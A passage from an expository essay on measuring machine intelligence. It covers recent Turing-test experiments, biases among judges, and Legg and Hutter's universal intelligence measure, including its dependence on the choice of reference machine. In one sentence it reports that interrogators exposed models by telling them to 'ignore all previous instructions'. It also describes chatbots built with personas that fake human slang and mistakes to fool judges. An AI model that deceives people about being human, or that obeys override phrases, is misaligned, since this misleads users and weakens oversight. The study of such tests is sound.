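Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the five-minute limit in other experiments explains the gap between 3% and 73%. Their own interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer, and very few decided within five. But the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, although in the games with a computer there was very little variation to predict, since interrogators were right in 36 of 37.

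Jones and Bergen tested the effect of the time limit. They recruited 205 more people on Prolific for 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Temtsin and colleagues reply that the GPT-5 and LLaMa figures are closer to 50% than GPT-4.5's, and ask what would happen with no limit. The fairest comparison is LLaMa, which played in both experiments with the same persona. Its rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%. Temtsin and colleagues would predict a fall, but with about 150 games in each experiment, it could easily be chance.

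Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran still longer games, of 30 to 100 minutes, in Finnish. They had expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to do worse than in English, because it has seen less Finnish and because written and everyday Finnish differ so much. They asked the model to write its own prompt instead of writing a persona for it. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. With so few verdicts, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the experiment can't show that judges were guessing. But it does make it hard to believe that a bit more time would expose any language model. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people correctly told real group discussions from generated ones 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect.

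The model and the prompt seem more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the language models that Jones and Bergen used. In New Zealand it was prompted to use formal language in answers of up to two sentences, whereas Jones and Bergen prompted their models to use slang. But the two experiments differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

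### Generous judges and suspicious judges

A judge who meets one witness at a time can tend to call everyone human or everyone a machine. Judges showed both tendencies at the first Loebner contest, an annual chatbot competition that ran from 1991 to 2019. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who was a referee there, describes the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges with no special expertise in computers spent about seven minutes with each of eight terminals. Six ran programs, and people typed at the other two. Each terminal had a single topic, and the rules forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". The judges ranked the terminals from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the computers ended and the people began.

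On average, the judges ranked both people above every program. But they called a program human in 8 of 60 verdicts, and 5 of those 8 went to Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It often repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns changed, sometimes wrongly. Shieber thought the topic a brilliant choice, because a reply that made no sense could pass for whimsy. Kenneth Colby's earlier program PARRY used a similar trick. It simulated a paranoid patient, and such patients also change the subject and ignore questions. Psychiatrists who read its conversations alongside those of real patients did no better than chance at picking out the program.

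Later programmers kept choosing characters of whom people expect little. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the winner of the 1998 contest claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old boy, convinced 33% of the judges at a test in 2014, according to *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016). Its supporters said it had passed, because Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing was forecasting progress, not setting a pass mark, and *Who are you?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

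The suspicious judges at the 1991 contest took Cynthia Clay, the contestant Legg and Hutter mention, for a computer in 3 of 10 verdicts. She was answering questions about Shakespeare. The judges took the programs for people in 8 of 60 verdicts, so they were more likely to take Clay for a machine than to take a typical program for a person.

Judges in recent tests have erred in both directions. In *Human or Not?*, an online game with two-minute chats and more than 1.5 million players, people were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot, so they mistook bots for people more often than people for bots. *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used recorded speech, found the opposite. Listeners correctly classified 84% of conversations between a person and a machine but only 70% of conversations between two people, so they took real people for machines almost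 twice as often as the reverse.

Language models have also served as judges, and some judge far too many participants to be human. In the same study, the model Baichuan-Audio recognised 82% of the human conversations, compared with 70% for the human listeners, but only 15% of those with a machine, because it classified most conversations as human. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into small group chats and asked all of them to identify the humans. The people were 72% accurate and the models 47%, and the models again judged too many participants to be human.

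The three-party design removes these leanings. Let $x_M$ and $x_H$ be how human the machine and the person seem to a judge, and let $c$ be the standard that a witness has to meet before she will say "human". When she meets the machine alone, it succeeds if

$$x_M > c$$

A generous judge has a low $c$ and a suspicious judge a high one, so the machine's score depends on her standard as well as on how it comes across. When she has to choose between the two witnesses, the machine succeeds if

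$$x_M > x_H$$

and $c$ no longer matters. Any extra humanity that she sees in everyone cancels too, as Proudfoot argued.

A judge's generosity doesn't cancel out if she is generous only to the machine. When she reads a meaning into a program's nonsense, she raises $x_M$ but not $x_H$. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can't succeed in their design merely by having an excuse for its mistakes, because it has to seem more human than the actual person in the other window. Their reply works well against Weintraub's program, which would have struggled beside someone who talked sense.

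A drawback of the design is that two kinds of error produce the same verdict. An interrogator who picks the machine as the human may have found the machine humanlike or suspected the person of being a machine, and we can only find out by asking her. A similar problem arose by accident in 1991. The organisers had planned for four people and told the judges that at least two of the terminals were human, but equipment failures left only two people. A judge who followed these instructions and mistook Clay for a computer had to call some computer human. Shieber thought this might account for one or two of the eight errors.

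### Cues that point the wrong way

A bad cue raises $x_M$ relative to $x_H$, so the three-party design does not remove its effect. Segersven and Henttonen's judges explained their verdict after every question, and in 23 cases they mentioned colloquial Finnish, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, so they would have done far better on this cue alone if they had treated it as a sign of a machine.

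Language had been a sensible cue in earlier imitation games, which sociologists have long used to study whether an outsider can pass as a member of a community. It was consistently the best way to catch a human impostor. People find it hard to pick up a group's way of speaking without living in the group, but language models apparently find it easy. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers in which the model had no trouble with climbing slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

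Similarly, Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned style, such as a typo. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the models' training data contain many descriptions of such experiences. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did. Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may simply have been better interrogators.

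One of the most accurate reasons judges gave in their study was that a witness had not known something an AI would know. In 1991, at least one judge reasoned in a similar way about Clay and was wrong, since the programs of the time knew hardly anything about Shakespeare or any other subject. The reasoning works better now because machines know much more. How reliable a cue is therefore depends on which machines are being tested, and a judge who keeps using the same cues can become less accurate as the machines change.

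### Judges who learn

A judge who changes her mind raises a different problem, because she applies a different standard in later verdicts than in earlier ones. Jones and Bergen limited this within a session by giving no feedback between rounds. They also had each interrogator meet a machine from each of four groups, so any learning should have affected all four groups about equally. The number of games already played significantly affected accuracy among Prolific participants, but not among undergraduates.

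Judges don't always get better at detecting AI with practice. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that judges in one earlier experiment got worse over time, and treats this as a sign that the test was badly run. It proposes longer conversations, a quiz beforehand and a bonus payment. Everyday experience with chatbots doesn't seem to help much either, since Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of how much people said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. Familiarity may even have helped ELIZA pass as human, if people used to polite assistants took its rudeness for a human trait.

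The three-party design cannot correct for what judges learn between experiments. If judges hear that slang is no longer a sign of a person, GPT-4.5's persona may do worse next year, even with the same model and prompt.

We can't tell from these tests how real experts would do against current models. Shieber reports that computer experts could easily spot the programs in 1991. The psychiatrists who judged PARRY were experts on patients rather than programs. Di Maio and colleagues broke down their results by profession, but 13 of their 17 people worked in computing, which leaves too few others for a comparison. Jones and Bergen list a test with experts in AI or psychology as future work.

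### How the make-up of the panel moves the score

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that machine A fools novices in 60% of games and experts in 20%. If a share $w$ of the panel are novices and the rest are experts, its score is

$$0.6w + 0.2(1 - w) = 0.2 + 0.4w$$

Machine A scores 52% with a panel of 80% novices and 28% with a panel of 80% experts. It reaches 50% whenever at least three quarters of the panel are novices. So two laboratories could test the same program correctly, and one could report that it passed while the other reported that it failed badly.

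One remedy is for every laboratory to use the same mix of judges. If every panel were 80% novices, a rise from 52% to 60% would have to come from the machine, the human witnesses or luck. But someone has to choose the mix, and the choice can decide which machine wins. Suppose that another machine, B, is less entertaining to talk to than A but harder to trick into a mistake, and fools novices and experts alike in 40% of games.

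| | 80% novices | Half and half | 80% experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 52% | 40% | 28% |
| Machine B | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A standard panel of novices would rank A above B, while a standard panel of experts would favor B. Researchers who agree on a panel will therefore get the same ranking, but that ranking still depends on which panel they chose. Some comparisons don't require such an agreement. For example, a third machine that fooled novices in 65% of games and experts in 30% would beat A on any panel drawn from the two groups. Researchers could show which comparisons these are by publishing a separate rate for each group instead of one pooled rate.

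Another way to isolate the observer is to keep the conversations and replace the judge. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) takes 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment and has language models decide which witness in each pair was human. Every judge reads the same conversations, so any difference between two judges' scores comes from the judges. However, the judges can no longer ask their own questions, and in Jones and Bergen's games the interrogators who asked unusual questions did best.

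A panel is also hard to keep fixed. Segersven and Henttonen argue that a result depends on at least four things: the model's competence in the field, the prompt, the signs of membership that the human participants share, and what those participants know about AI. The last two depend on the participants, so they can change even if a laboratory recruits 80% novices every year. For example, next year's novices may already have heard about the slang.

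## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) propose a measure of intelligence that does not need a panel of judges, which is hard to choose and keep fixed. They start from what psychologists mean by intelligence and arrive at a formula that gives every agent a score between 0 and 1.

### From a definition in words to a stream of rewards

Legg and Hutter looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence had in common. In nearly all of them, someone deals with an environment and tries to succeed at something. Most also stress learning or adapting, which implies that the person doesn't know the environment beforehand. From these common features, Legg and Hutter derived their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They deliberately left out abilities such as planning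 and abstract thought. In their view, intelligence is the effect of such abilities, and a machine might achieve the same effect with abilities that people don't have.

An agent also needs a way to find out what its goal is. A tester can explain the goal to a person but not to a dog, so dog trainers use treats. Legg and Hutter use the reward signal from reinforcement learning in the same way. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning $1 if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a capable agent will learn this from the results and change its guess.

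The environment includes the rules that decide the reward, so chess that rewards the winner and chess that rewards the loser are two different environments, although the board and the moves are the same. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification because, strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. They think a separate "goal system" would represent this more accurately.

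### Why total reward has a limit

Agents that earn rewards forever can have infinite totals, which can't be used to rank them. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward in round $i$ by $\gamma^i$, where the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. But the choice of $\gamma$ can change which agent ranks higher. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. If we average the rewards using the discounts as weights, the first agent scores 0.90 and the second 0.21 when $\gamma$ is 0.95, but the second leads by 0.94 to 0.90 when $\gamma$ is 0.999.

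Legg and Hutter wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions" that changes with a free parameter. They therefore dropped $\gamma$ and allowed only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. For example, one of their environments gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if the agent's action differs from its previous one. Even a perfect agent's total reward can't exceed $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \ldots = 1$.

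This doesn't settle how much patience is worth, which now depends on the relative weights of environments that give reward early and environments that give it late.

### Why simpler environments count for more

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. This includes random environments. For example, a very short program can calculate that a fair coin has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, even though no program can predict the tosses. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity.

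Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers but continues with 58, and an examiner would mark 58 wrong even though nothing in the data rules it out. Legg and Hutter conclude that preferring simple explanations is part of being intelligent, and that a good measure should reward agents for it on average.

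Legg and Hutter sometimes care more about whether an action was likely to succeed than about whether it did. Suppose a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and pockets it if she says no. By the 13th note, any intelligent player will say yes. But she doesn't know that he will shoot her if she says yes to that one, so a player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by saying no. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer, because it was more likely to succeed given what the player knew. That seems right, but it assumes a view about which surprises are likely, which the player's experience of twelve notes doesn't give her.

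They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing:

$$K_U(x) = \min_{p}\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $x$ is a string of 0s and 1s, $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the reference machine on which the program runs. $U$ must be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. For an environment, $K_U(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

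The weight of an environment is then $2^{-K_U(\mu)}$, so each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight. This is also the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Legg and Hutter require a "prefix" machine, on which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1.

A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. An intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is easy, but it still gets a low weight because it is complex.

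The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. They also say that people differ enormously in what they call simple, and suspect that superintelligent machines might too. Some machine learning researchers defend a preference for simple hypotheses, but the defence they cite does not assume that the truth is simple.

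This objection applies to only part of the weighting. There are infinitely many environments and their weights have a finite total, so the weights must shrink towards zero however we list the environments. But this doesn't determine which environments come early in the list. Legg and Hutter put those with short programs first, and which environments have short programs depends on the reference machine.

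### The formula and the agents it ranks

Universal intelligence, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the sum of an agent's expected rewards, each multiplied by the weight of the environment:

$$\Upsilon_U(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K_U(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1.
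- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$.
- $K_U(\mu)$ is the complexity of $\mu$ on the reference machine $U$.

Legg and Hutter write $\Upsilon(\pi)$ and leave out the subscript $U$.

An agent that acts at random gets a low score because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores badly. It is superb at chess but can't do anything else, and chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. If the reward went to the loser, Deep Blue would still play to win and would get no reward. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. This learner fails in the environment that rewards alternating between actions, because it ignores its own last action. A learner that looks two rounds back can succeed there, and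 one that also plans two rounds ahead should do better.

AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the maximum score. It considers every computable environment, adjusts their weights as observations come in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent scores higher because AIXI starts from the same weights that the score uses. No computer could run it, since no program can calculate $K$ for every string. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher than a human.

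### The case against the Turing test

Legg and Hutter object that a machine can be intelligent without passing the Turing test, and that the test measures humanness because it requires machines to fake human mistakes. Turing acknowledged that a thinking machine might fail, so the objection applies more to using the test as a general scale of intelligence than to his own claims for it.

Legg and Hutter also report Block's objection about the lookup table, but point out that it applies to any test of outward behaviour, including theirs. If such a table did well across a huge range of environments, they would accept its high score. A defender of the Turing test could likewise accept a table that did well in conversation, so the objection gives no reason to prefer one measure to the other.

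In 2007, Legg and Hutter also argued that AI was far from passing an unrestricted Turing test, so the test gave researchers little guidance, and that restricted contests encouraged programmers to fake human fallibility. The first point is now out of date, at least for short games. The second has held up rather well, since GPT-4.5 passed only when it used a slangy persona.

Legg and Hutter's remaining complaint about the Turing test is that the result depends on who the judges are. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), the first version of their paper, contrasts the test's panel of judges with their own measure, which they describe as free of such subjectivity. The 2007 version repeats the claim: "Universal intelligence does not depend on any subjective criteria." Yet a few lines earlier they admit that "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference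 machine". They discuss this as bias, as if it had no bearing on whether the measure is objective.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

They took comfort from a well-known result about Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose $U$ and $W$ are two universal machines. Because $W$ is universal, there is a program $q$ that makes it imitate $U$, much as an emulator lets a laptop run games written for an old console. Any program for $U$ will then run on $W$ with $q$ in front of it, so no string's complexity on $W$ can exceed its complexity on $U$ by more than the length of $q$. The same argument works in the other direction with a different emulator. If $c$ is the length of the longer emulator, then for every string $x$

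$$K_U(x) - c \;\le\; K_W(x) \;\le\; K_U(x) + c$$

This is the invariance theorem, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives in the same two-sided form. The constant $c$ depends on the two machines but not on $x$.

Since a difference of $c$ bits changes a weight by a factor of at most $2^c$, the same limit applies to the whole sum:

$$2^{-c}\,\Upsilon_U(\pi) \;\le\; \Upsilon_W(\pi) \;\le\; 2^{c}\,\Upsilon_U(\pi)$$

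Legg and Hutter say that $c$ will be small for reasonable machines, but *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that $c$ is as large as the code for an interpreter from one machine to the other. Even a 100-bit interpreter would allow a score to change by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

A constant of 100 bits hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a million bits. But universal intelligence gives the most weight to environments with very short programs, for which a difference of 100 bits is enormous.

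In Solomonoff induction, a method that predicts a sequence by giving shorter programs more weight, experience can correct a poor choice of machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that for a computable sequence without randomness, changing the machine changes the limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. However, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that this invariance is far from guaranteeing that two machines lead to the same predictions. In universal intelligence, the agent learns within each environment, but nothing corrects the weights of the environments.

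According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field deal with the choice of machine by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. The claim that agent A is more intelligent than agent B usually doesn't hold for every universal machine. The inequality above guarantees that A scores higher than B on all of them only if A's score on one machine is more than $2^{2c}$ times B's, because changing the machine could divide A's score by $2^c$ and multiply B's by $2^c$.

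### Two agents and two reference machines

A small example shows how the order can change. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent B can expect 0.3 and 0.8. On machine $U$ the maze has a complexity of 2 bits and the card game 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32:

$$\Upsilon_U(A) = \tfrac14(0.9) + \tfrac1{32}(0.2) \approx 0.231 \qquad \Upsilon_U(B) = \tfrac14(0.3) + \tfrac1{32}(0.8) = 0.100$$

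Machine $W$ happens to have short instructions for dealing cards and none for drawing mazes, so the complexities are the other way round.

| Reference machine | Maze | Card game | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 2 bits | 5 bits | 0.231 | 0.100 |
| $W$ | 5 bits | 2 bits | 0.078 | 0.209 |

The agents play exactly as before, but B now scores higher. The invariance theorem still holds. The complexities differ by 3 bits, so a score may change by a factor of up to 8. A's score falls by a factor of about 3, and B's roughly doubles. A would have needed 64 times B's score on $U$ to guarantee that it stayed ahead, but it had only 2.3 times B's score.

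Without the weights the agents would tie, since each earns 1.1 in total. The difference in their scores therefore depends entirely on which environment has the shorter program. Real programs would be much longer than 2 or 5 bits, but adding 100 bits to all four lengths would shrink every score by the same factor without changing either ranking.

A would rank above B under any weighting of the environments if it earned at least as much reward as B in every environment and more in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments. They call the measure, which Hutter invented with Legg, "entirely subjective".

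### The reference machine as an observer

The reference machine is a clear case of an observer entering a measure as a parameter, like the frame of reference for a train's velocity. It is not an instrument, because $U$ and $W$ don't give conflicting readings of some further quantity that one of them gets wrong. It also doesn't make intelligence response-dependent, because it fixes the weights before the agent has done anything, whereas an interrogator responds to what the agent does.

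Legg and Hutter rejected the discount $\gamma$ because they didn't want their definition of intelligence to vary with a free parameter. By the same standard, they have given a different definition for each universal machine. Their claim about subjective criteria is true in a narrower sense. Once two laboratories agree on a fixed machine $U$, the formula gives both the same number without relying on anyone's opinion. A panel of judges can't guarantee such consistent results, because people change.

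*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) starts from universal intelligence, which it calls "practically uncomputable", and replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. This simplification makes the weights easier to see, because anyone who uses it has to choose them explicitly, whereas in the original they follow from the choice of $U$.

The choice of reference machine can also build a lot of knowledge into the measure. Legg and Hutter suggest that a tester who wants the measure to reflect knowledge of the world could define complexity relative to a body of text such as Wikipedia, so that environments that are easy to describe with its help count for more. *Artificiality's First Exam* points out that a language model can serve as a reference machine if its output is deterministic. Which environments count as simple would then depend partly on what the model had learned from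 human writing.

Legg and Hutter hoped that the choice of reference machine would matter little in practice. They expected only minor effects for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machines were simple. In 2006 they warned that the effect could be significant for agents less complex than the reference machine. In 2007 they wrote instead that the order of their simple example agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine, but they offered no proof.

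The score then depends on which machines count as natural. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's number of states and symbols, but this is only one way to measure simplicity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a defence of Solomonoff's method, describes the measure of simplicity that Turing machines provide as "essentially objective". But in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter had called identifying natural machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still claims only a partial answer. Without an agreed answer, it is best to name the machine along with the score.

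Fixing the machine doesn't rule out mistakes, because nobody can calculate $K$ in general. A tester can find a short program for an environment but usually can't be sure that there is no shorter one. Missing a shorter program makes the environment seem too complex, so the tester gives it too little weight and the scores come out too low. Suppose the tester uses machine $U$ and misses the 2-bit program for the maze, finding only a 5-bit one. Both agents then score 0.034, and he reports a tie. This is observer error bias in the strict sense, since the correct scores on $U$ are 0.231 and 0.100, with A ahead.

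## How far the choice of reference machine can move the score

In the example of the maze and the card game, changing the reference machine reversed the order of two agents but changed neither score by more than a factor of about three. The effect can be far larger when the sum covers every computable environment. The machines used to prove this are contrived, and a tester is unlikely to choose one by accident. There is less evidence on more ordinary machines, but it is more reassuring.

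### A machine built around one environment

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a tester can make almost the whole score depend on any single environment. Suppose the tester picks the card game. He takes an ordinary reference machine and builds a new one with these rules:

- The program "1" runs the card game.
- If a program starts with ten 0s, the new machine skips them and runs the rest on the ordinary machine.
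- Any other program runs forever and produces nothing.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run any program that has ten 0s in front. But the card game now has a one-bit program and therefore a weight of 1/2, while all other environments together have a weight of at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. For every agent $\pi$,

$$\tfrac12 V^{\pi}_{\text{cards}} \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac12 V^{\pi}_{\text{cards}} + 0.001$$

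Agent A, whose expected reward in the card game is 0.2, scores about 0.10, and agent B, whose expected reward is 0.8, scores about 0.40. Their performance in the maze hardly affects these scores. If the tester had picked chess instead, Deep Blue would outscore any agent that was noticeably worse at chess, no matter what else that agent could do. Legg and Hutter's low ranking of Deep Blue therefore depends on using a reference machine that has no very short program for chess.

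Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, concludes that the measure is unbiased only if the reference machine is constrained in some way. He doesn't think a constraint can spread the weight evenly across environments. The weights have to shrink towards zero, so on every machine a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the score.

Giving all environments equal weight wouldn't help either. Hibbard considers environments with a limited number of states that never return to the same state during a trial, and he gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 next, another with the same history gives 0, so an agent can't use experience to predict its next reward. If those are the only two rewards, the best learner and an agent that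 acts at random both average 0.5.

So a measure has to favour some environments to tell agents apart, and the tester has to choose suitable ones. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which he expects would make them more like the physical world. He would also set a minimum program length, so that a few very short programs can't dominate.

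### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter asked how a bad choice of reference machine affects AIXI, the agent with the maximum score. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards, and that a fixed discount keeps the total reward finite, whereas Legg and Hutter had avoided explicit discounting. Leike and Hutter's class of environments is also slightly larger, since it includes some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

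A universal prior gives each of these environments a positive weight, and the weights sum to at most 1. Leike and Hutter state most of their results for priors instead of machines, but the survey *Solomonoff induction* explains that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights. The weighted environments form a mixture, $\xi$, which behaves like an environment drawn at random according to the weights. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in $\xi$, so there is a different AIXI for each prior.

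Now take any computable policy $\pi$, such as always doing nothing. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. As soon as the agent does anything else, it goes to what they call "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. They then combine the two environments, using a small number $\varepsilon$:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

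Every environment still has a positive weight, so $\xi'$ also corresponds to a universal prior. Leike and Hutter call it dogmatic.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. An AIXI with this prior starts out 99% confident that it is in $\nu$. While it follows $\pi$, no experience can change that confidence, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ produce the same observations with the same probabilities. At each step it has two options:

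- If it follows $\pi$, it can expect whatever $\pi$ would go on to earn in $\xi$.
- If it does anything else, it will get 0 if it is in $\nu$ and at most 1 if it isn't. It can therefore expect at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is just under 0.01.

AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as the expected reward from $\pi$ stays above 0.01. The theorem holds for any computable policy, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any positive $\varepsilon$.

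AIXI reasons correctly throughout, because following the policy is the best choice given this prior. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but not what other actions would bring, since it never tries them. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that predicts a sequence of bits and gets every third one right. A dogmatic AIXI will keep following this policy, although it could be right half the time by tossing a coin.

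The same trap exists for other agents that start from a prior over environments and maximise expected reward. Leike and Hutter mention one notable exception, which applies when the agent looks far enough ahead and the class contains only environments where it can always get from any state to any other. This class excludes hell because an agent cannot leave it.

### AIXI near the bottom, doing nothing near the top

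One way to give AIXI a terrible score is to keep the tester's reference machine and change AIXI's. Because later rewards are discounted, only a limited number of early rounds matter much, and a lookup table can store what the worst possible agent would do in them. This table is a computable policy with nearly the lowest possible score. If AIXI's new machine makes it dogmatic about this policy, AIXI will follow the policy through those rounds and score almost as badly.

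The other way is to keep AIXI as it is and change the tester's machine, which doesn't require a dogmatic prior. The tester finds AIXI's first action and constructs an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. The tester's new machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. AIXI is therefore guaranteed the highest score only if it and the tester use the same machine.

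Any computable policy also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under a prior that is dogmatic about that policy. If the prior is dogmatic about doing nothing, the top-scoring agent does nothing for as long as it matters to the score, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost the same. From the formula for $\xi'$, the idle agent's own score falls to about half of what it was under $\xi$. It still ranks high because the threat of hell brings the best possible score down to nearly the same level.

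If only the first $m$ rounds count, a tester can choose a reference machine on which all agents get the same score. Leike and Hutter construct one for agents with two buttons. The first $m$ bits of every program determine, round by round, whether the buttons are swapped. In a random program these bits are random, so both buttons have the same expected reward. The machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, which Leike and Hutter regard as unnatural. Agents' scores may also differ if later rounds count.

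### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

No policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy beats it in this way, so every policy is Pareto optimal.

If agent C does better than agent D in some environment, the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. Leike and Hutter describe a "buddy environment" for D, which replays that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes D's action and 0 forever to any other agent. D does better than C there, so C doesn't do at least as well as D in every environment.

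The proof assumes that environments can give rewards of 0 and 1, and that the class contains every environment of Leike and Hutter's kind. D need not be computable, because the buddy environment contains only one finite history and one action. Since the buddy environment has finitely many states, the result also holds for much smaller classes.

These theorems prove that bad machines exist, but not that they are common. Nobody would construct the buddy environment or the dogmatic prior except to favour a particular policy. On an ordinary machine, most buddy environments would have long programs and tiny weights.

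### A test with random programs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned universal intelligence into a test that a computer can run, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight instructions, which move left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read, write, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can be unpredictable.

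They generate an environment by choosing random symbols until an end marker comes up. Short programs come up more often, so they need no further weight. The score is the average reward over $N$ sampled programs:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here $\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward that the agent earned in one trial with program $p_i$. The tester doesn't have to calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so they can't get the score wrong by overlooking a shorter program. In an earlier test, the C-test, calculating the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

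In each round, the environment reads the agent's actions and writes an observation and a reward, scaled to between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness discarded the roughly 10% of programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. The first bit of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average. They used fixed-length trials and did not discount later rewards, because discounting would give the least weight to the rounds in which the agent has learned the most.

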